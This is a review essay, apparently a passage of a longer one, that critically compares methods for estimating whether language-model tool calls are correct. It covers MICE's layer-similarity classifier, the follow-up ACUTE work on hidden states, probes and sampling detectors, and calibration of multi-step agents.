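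The high-risk scores look more fragile when converted into credits. Over 750 queries, MICE RF earned about 18, 17 and 10 net credits with the three models, while a perfect policy would have earned more than 200 with any of them. One more wrong call subtracts 9 credits, half of Llama3-8B's total and almost all of Llama3.2-3B's. A correct call mislabeled as wrong could have lowered the measured total by the same amount.

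The medium-risk result is much more robust. Each mistake there subtracted only 1 credit, and MICE RF scored about 75, 54 and 53 credits, compared with 20, 0 and 0 for NWKR.

### Tools missing from the training data

Developers often add tools to an agent, and they may have no labelled calls for a new one. To simulate this, Subramani and colleagues trained 50 classifiers of each type, leaving a different API out of the training data each time, and tested each classifier only on calls to the omitted API. The pooled results cover the whole test set.

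| Model | MICE RF, AUC-ETCU with all APIs | AUC-ETCU with API left out | High risk with API left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.144 | 0.096 | −0.016 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.104 | 0.073 | −0.008 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.095 | 0.049 | −0.068 |

MICE fell to the level of HRE and NWKR and was no longer statistically distinguishable from them. This comparison is a little unfair to MICE, because those two baselines had trained on all 50 APIs. But at high risk, the comparison with doing nothing is more important, and MICE RF lost credits on all three models, including about 51 over the 750 queries with Llama3.2-3B.

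According to its abstract, MICE "can generalize zero-shot to unseen APIs". That is fair if it means matching ordinary recalibration on average, but it would be a bad reason to trust MICE RF with a dangerous new tool. In favor of MICE RF, Subramani and colleagues note that its estimates for unseen APIs still spread out more than those of the baselines, but a wide spread only helps if the high estimates are right. MICE LR was safer here. It scored 0.000 at high risk on every model, and its AUC-ETCU fell by only about 0.01.

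The test was also easier than a real deployment. The APIs were new to the classifier but apparently not to the language model, which could still use demonstrations of the left-out API in its prompt. If a tool were new to both, the language model's calls to it could well look different in every layer.

### How many labelled calls it needs

Subramani and colleagues retrained the estimators for Llama3-8B on between 25 and 750 examples, repeating this 100 times with different random groups. NWKR was best up to about 150 examples and then stopped improving, because it has only one input and can learn all it can use from little data. MICE RF started out worse but kept improving, and with 300 examples it beat NWKR trained on all 1,500.

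A small team could label 300 examples by hand, which is about six per API. The unseen-API result suggests that it matters a lot which APIs the examples come from. A team with 300 labelled calls for its old tools and none for a new one has no good evidence that MICE RF will help with the new one.

### What the layers contribute

The lead of MICE could in principle come from a better use of raw confidence alone. Subramani and colleagues checked by taking inputs away. For Llama3-8B, the AUC-ETCU scores were:

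| Inputs | MICE LR | MICE RF |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence only | 0.120 | 0.003 |
| All inputs | 0.125 | 0.144 |

Adding all 31 layer similarities to logistic regression raises its score by only 0.005. With raw confidence as its only input, logistic regression is equivalent to Platt scaling with a penalty on large weights, and it scores 0.120, slightly above NWKR.

The random forest scored 0.003 with raw confidence alone. Overfitting is a more likely explanation than raw confidence being useless, since logistic regression did well with the same input. The forest has 1,000 trees, each up to 20 levels deep, and with a single input they can split the training data into tiny groups whose outcomes are all right or all wrong. This produces extreme probabilities, which AUC-ETCU penalizes severely when they are wrong.

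The forest scored 0.129 using only the similarities, which beats NWKR's 0.118. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the layers hold usable information about whether a call is correct. Adding raw confidence raised the score to 0.144, so raw confidence provides some information that the similarities don't.

Raw confidence was still the most important single input for Llama3-8B, with roughly three times the importance of a typical similarity in the forest and twice the weight in the logistic regression. But there are 31 similarities, so if each has a third of the importance of raw confidence, together they have about ten times its importance.

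Some findings support the gradual-refinement hypothesis that late jumps are a bad sign, but they don't establish it. At some layers, the drafts of correct calls were slightly more similar to their final call than the drafts of incorrect calls were to theirs. In two of the three models, the second half of the layers also helped more than the first half. But the learned weights showed no clear pattern across layers, and Subramani and colleagues caution that the data may not determine those weights precisely. Neighboring layers produce similar drafts, so a classifier can shift weight from one layer to the next with little effect on its predictions.

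The similarities may also be useful for a reason unrelated to refinement. They depend on the text of the call, so a random forest could use them to infer roughly which API the model is calling and how long the arguments are, and then learn how often calls to each API match the reference. The unseen-API test gives this explanation some support. A general rule about late jumps should carry over to a new API, yet MICE RF's score for Llama3-8B fell from 0.144 to 0.096, below the base-rate estimator's 0.104.

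A more direct test would compare calls to the same API with the same raw confidence, and check whether those that settled at an earlier layer were correct more often. It would also need labels that accept "NYC" for "New York", because a model may well switch between two equally good wordings until the last layer, and exact matching would count some of those late changes as errors.

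## What later studies found on other models and tasks

The MICE experiment covered one dataset and one family of small models. Subramani lists both as limitations in his 2026 overview, along with the computation needed for a second language model and the assumption that holding back a tool call always scores 0. He and new co-authors designed ACUTE to fix all four, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Several other groups tested ways of catching wrong tool calls that year, but none ran MICE.

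### ACUTE: using the hidden states directly

ACUTE keeps MICE's classifier but changes its inputs, so it doesn't decode any drafts or compute BERTScore. The simplest version gives the classifier the hidden state from a single layer, averaged over the output tokens. Another version shrinks every layer's averaged vector to 10 or 20 numbers so that the classifier can use all layers at once. It does this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. A third version measures the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between each layer's averaged vector and the last layer's. This gives one number per layer, as in MICE, and Subramani and colleagues describe it as an approximation of MICE.

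They tested six models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three tasks: tool calls from a dataset called APIGen, multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and one-sentence summaries of scientific papers (SciTLDR). These are the average AUC-EURO scores, where 1 is an oracle:

| Estimator | APIGen | MMLU | SciTLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| HRE | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
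| NWKR | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| ACUTE, cosine similarities | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| ACUTE, one late layer | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| ACUTE, 20 PCA components per layer | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

On tool calls, a base-rate estimator scored 0.777, so NWKR's 0.78 is hardly an improvement. The best version of ACUTE closed a little under half the gap between the base rate and the oracle, and the cosine version closed about a quarter. Reducing each layer to a single similarity therefore seems to discard much useful information.

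That is a bad sign for MICE's design but not a direct test of it, because Subramani and colleagues did not include MICE among the baselines. The cosine version compares averaged vectors, while MICE compares decoded text token by token, so MICE could have scored higher or lower than 0.83.

ACUTE's lead on tool calls seems to come from the hidden states. When Subramani and colleagues mixed random noise into the inputs of the 20-component version, its score fell steadily, reaching the base rate of 0.778 with pure noise. ACUTE also needed few labelled examples. On Gemma 3 12B, the PCA and single-layer versions did better with 25 training calls than HRE or NWKR with 1,000, whereas MICE's random forest had needed about 300 to overtake NWKR. The best version's smECE was 0.06, against 0.02 for NWKR, but such differences were not statistically significant.

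Adding raw confidence to ACUTE's PCA inputs raised AUC-EURO by at most 0.002, although it had clearly helped MICE's random forest. A likely reason is that a model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, so ACUTE's inputs already contain most of the information in raw confidence, while MICE's similarity scores contain much less of it.

ACUTE helped little, if at all, on summaries, where no version beat the baselines by more than about 0.01. Subramani and colleagues counted a summary as correct if its word overlap with a human reference passed a cut-off, and only about 22% did. A model has no access to the reference's wording, so its hidden states may contain little information about this kind of correctness.

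Subramani and colleagues also tested ACUTE on a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. On tool calling, the best version of ACUTE scored 0.872 and the best baseline scored 0.820. This gain is about half the average gain on the six smaller models, so it doesn't support their suggestion that ACUTE may help models like Qwen3-30B more.

### How slow MICE is

In an appendix, Subramani and colleagues call MICE "computationally infeasible" and estimate that it makes each query take 40 to 50 times as long. The extra time comes from the logit lens and from running DeBERTa, BERTScore's language model, on every layer's draft.

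The factor of 40 to 50 is an estimate, not a measurement, and it assumes that the main model is the same size as DeBERTa. It is probably far too high for a large main model. Computation grows roughly in proportion to model size, so if the main model were ten times as large as DeBERTa, scoring 31 drafts would take about three times as much computation as writing the call, plus the computation for the logit lens. DeBERTa can also process the drafts in parallel, while the main model has to write its call one token at a time. MICE would still be slow compared with ACUTE. Qwen3-30B took 15.75 seconds to answer an APIGen query, and ACUTE's random forest took 0.00007 seconds to score the answer once it had the inputs.

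### Who has access to the hidden states

Subramani and colleagues respond to the objection that outsiders can't use MICE or ACUTE on a closed model. They say that the model's developers always have access to its internals, and that competition gives developers a reason to make their models more trustworthy.

This is a good answer for a developer that runs its own agents, but it is less helpful to a customer, who has to wait for the developer to offer a confidence estimate. The estimator also needs labelled calls, ideally to the customer's own tools, so the customer might have to share those calls with the developer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can avoid depending on the developer.

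The simpler methods also require access to a model's token probabilities. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* that leading closed models tend not to disclose these. Without them, a customer can't compute raw confidence or recalibrate it with HRE or NWKR. The remaining options are to sample several answers and check whether they agree, or to ask the model how sure it is.

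### Probes on tool calls

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, like ACUTE's single-layer version. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested a simple probe that applies logistic regression to the hidden state at the last token of the call. They used 750 queries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calling, and 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They left four of the models out of the main analysis for making too many errors.

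For most of the other 14 models, AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means wrong calls are perfectly separated from correct ones. AUROC was about 0.06 higher for 70B models than for 8B models, and it peaked in the middle to late layers. For most models, the most common error was a plausible but wrong value, such as "venus williams" in a question about Serena Williams. A probe may be more likely than MICE to catch such an error, because the hidden state may contain information about the request as well as the call.

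A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 can still flag many correct calls. To catch 90% of the wrong calls, probes on 8B models also flagged 50–60% of the correct ones. If a model gets 850 of 1,000 calls right, that means catching 135 of the 150 errors but also flagging 425 to 510 correct calls. Probes on 70B models flagged about 34% of the correct calls.

Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some kinds of error, such as wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors, and tested them on others, such as unnecessary calls, invented tools or parameters, and arguments of the wrong type. AUROC stayed above 0.75 for many models, and transfer worked better in the larger ones. This suggests that the probes learn something general about wrong calls, but it does not show that a probe would work on a tool missing from its training data, where MICE lost its advantage.

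Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models in the MICE experiment, was among the four models excluded because it got only 53% of its calls right. In a separate test, probes on it reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, higher than on most of the more accurate models. Its errors may have been easy to spot, since 37% of its calls had an argument of the wrong type.

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with sampling. The probe was a small neural network that used the last layer's hidden states at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket. The sampling method ran the agent three times on the same query and checked whether the calls agreed. The test queries came from Glaive, a dataset of synthetic conversations, and mostly involved calculations.

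| Model | Wrong calls caught by probe | Wrong calls caught by sampling | Accuracy of probe | Accuracy of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Qwen-7B was the only one of the three models on which Healy and colleagues' probe caught more wrong calls than sampling did, and just 34% of the calls the probe flagged there were wrong. Sampling almost never flagged a correct call. Healy and colleagues report higher recall for the probe on all three models, but they average the probe's recall over correct and wrong calls. The probe's clear advantage is that it doesn't need to run the agent again.

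The Llama results are also slightly inconsistent. In the probe's results, 43% of the calls were wrong. A method that caught 73% of those with no false alarms would have an accuracy of about 0.89, not the reported 0.94. Healy and colleagues may have scored the two methods on different sets of calls, so the size of sampling's lead is uncertain.

Three of the MICE researchers also worked on *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), a later study for an ICML workshop. Probes that used eight layers instead of one reached an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.97 on Glaive, across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Detectors that use only the model's attention patterns (which tokens it draws on when processing each token) did about as well. Noël and colleagues recommend a different detector for each model size,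 but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the evidence for this advice is weak. At 3 billion parameters, for instance, the attention detector scored 0.957 and the probe scored 0.947, each with a margin of error of about 0.03 or 0.04.

Unlike Yeats and colleagues, they didn't find that larger models were easier to probe. The two largest models had some of the lowest probe scores on Glaive. On a harder selection from BFCL, the probe's AUROC was 0.90 for Llama-3B and 0.68 for Llama-8B, but with only 500 queries per model, the Llama-8B figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.83.

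### Do output probabilities already reveal the errors?

If raw confidence separates correct calls from wrong ones well enough, nobody needs hidden states. The evidence on this conflicts.

Ye and colleagues tested eight models with up to 12 billion parameters on BFCL. Raw confidence had an average AUROC of 0.76 over four kinds of task combined. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72. This well-known method samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how much the groups vary. Grouping the calls by their parsed structure raised its AUROC to 0.74. More samples or more random sampling closed the remaining gap with raw confidence on queries the tools could answer, but sampling takes many times as much computation.

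Sampling helps less with function calls because models write them with little variation. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to trivia questions. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B added an unnecessary `year=1882` when looking up the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss*. The sampled answers all repeated the mistake and differed only in details such as quotation marks. However, the model had assigned the token `year` a slightly lower probability, which raw confidence reflects.

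Even an AUROC below 0.8 can be useful. When Ye and colleagues dropped the 30% of calls with the lowest confidence, accuracy rose from 79% to 86% on queries that needed several calls and came with more tools than necessary.

Noël and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Their abstract reports that token probabilities gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.62, close to chance, "across seven models". But their results table covers only five models, and only three of those, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, fall in that range. Gemma 4 2B scored 0.672. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, is listed at 0.655 only because Noël and colleagues reversed the scale. Its score without the reversal is 0.346, which means it was more confident in its wrong calls than in its correct ones.

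The two studies differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Ye and colleagues | Noël and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | BFCL | Glaive |
| Models | Eight, 0.5B to 12B | Five, 1B to 14B |
| Output that can't be parsed as a call | Left out | Counted as an error |
| Average or typical AUROC | 0.76 | 0.51 to 0.67, with one model reversed |

Ye and colleagues left out unparseable output because a program can't execute it, so it does no harm. This made little difference to their own comparison, since only 3.4% of outputs were unparseable. It could matter more on Glaive if the models often answered in ordinary text instead of calling a tool. A model may write such an answer with high confidence, and Noël and colleagues would count it as a confident error. The choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the studies' results, because Qwen2.5-3B was in both and scored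 only 0.579 on Glaive.

The dataset can't be the whole explanation either. Healy and colleagues also used Glaive, and their sampling method was about 94% accurate, but in the workshop study, sampling five answers was no better than chance for four of the five models. The two studies used different models and ran them differently, and details like these seem to matter a great deal.

In ACUTE's results on APIGen, recalibrated raw confidence was barely better than the base rate, which suggests that raw confidence contained little information about which calls were correct. On BFCL it contained quite a lot, and the probes of Yeats and colleagues did only somewhat better on similar queries. How much hidden states improve confidence estimates may therefore depend mostly on how bad raw confidence is for a particular model and set of tools. A developer with labelled calls can easily check this before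 building a probe.

Ye and colleagues also left out tokens that the call format dictates, such as the equals sign after a parameter name. This lowered the smECE of raw confidence from 0.147 to 0.091, but the small gain in AUROC was not significant. The result supports excluding formatting tokens in MICE. Subramani and colleagues kept these tokens in the ACUTE experiments because they were hard to identify, which probably made raw confidence look worse calibrated than it would have without them. This matters less for ACUTE's lead over HRE and NWKR, since those methods correct the calibration anyway.

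### Agents that take many steps

MICE scores one call at a time, but one mistake can lead to another. For example, an agent might look up the wrong customer and then issue a refund to that customer's account. The refund call may be right given what the agent has found, so an estimator could reasonably give it a high probability. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Noël and colleagues tested chains in which one call depends on the result of another.

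*Agentic Confidence Calibration*, another ICML 2026 paper, estimates confidence for an agent's whole run. Its method feeds warning signs from across the steps, such as unstable decisions or sudden changes in confidence, to a simple model that estimates whether the final answer is correct. The paper reports better calibration and better separation of right from wrong answers than strong baselines on eight benchmarks. A general version also had the lowest ECE on GAIA, which was not in its training data, though a low ECE alone doesn't make an estimator useful. Because the method judges complete runs, it can't stop a harmful call partway through, so an agent that can delete files would still need a check on each call.

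The type of tool also affects how confident a model says it is. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to state its confidence in its answers with and without tools, then looked at the questions it got wrong both ways. Its average confidence in those wrong answers rose from 0.86–0.88 to 0.95–0.97 after training to use web search, but fell from about 0.97 to 0.87–0.89 after training to run code for maths problems.

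Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy search results and the definite feedback from running code. That is plausible, but the search questions were trivia and the code questions were maths, so the subject could also have played a part. The model with code was still badly overconfident. The finding on search also points to a separate problem for a method like MICE, because a correct search call can still return a misleading page, and a probability for the call doesn't account for that.

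None of these studies tested MICE in a deployed agent, and Subramani reports no such test in his overview.
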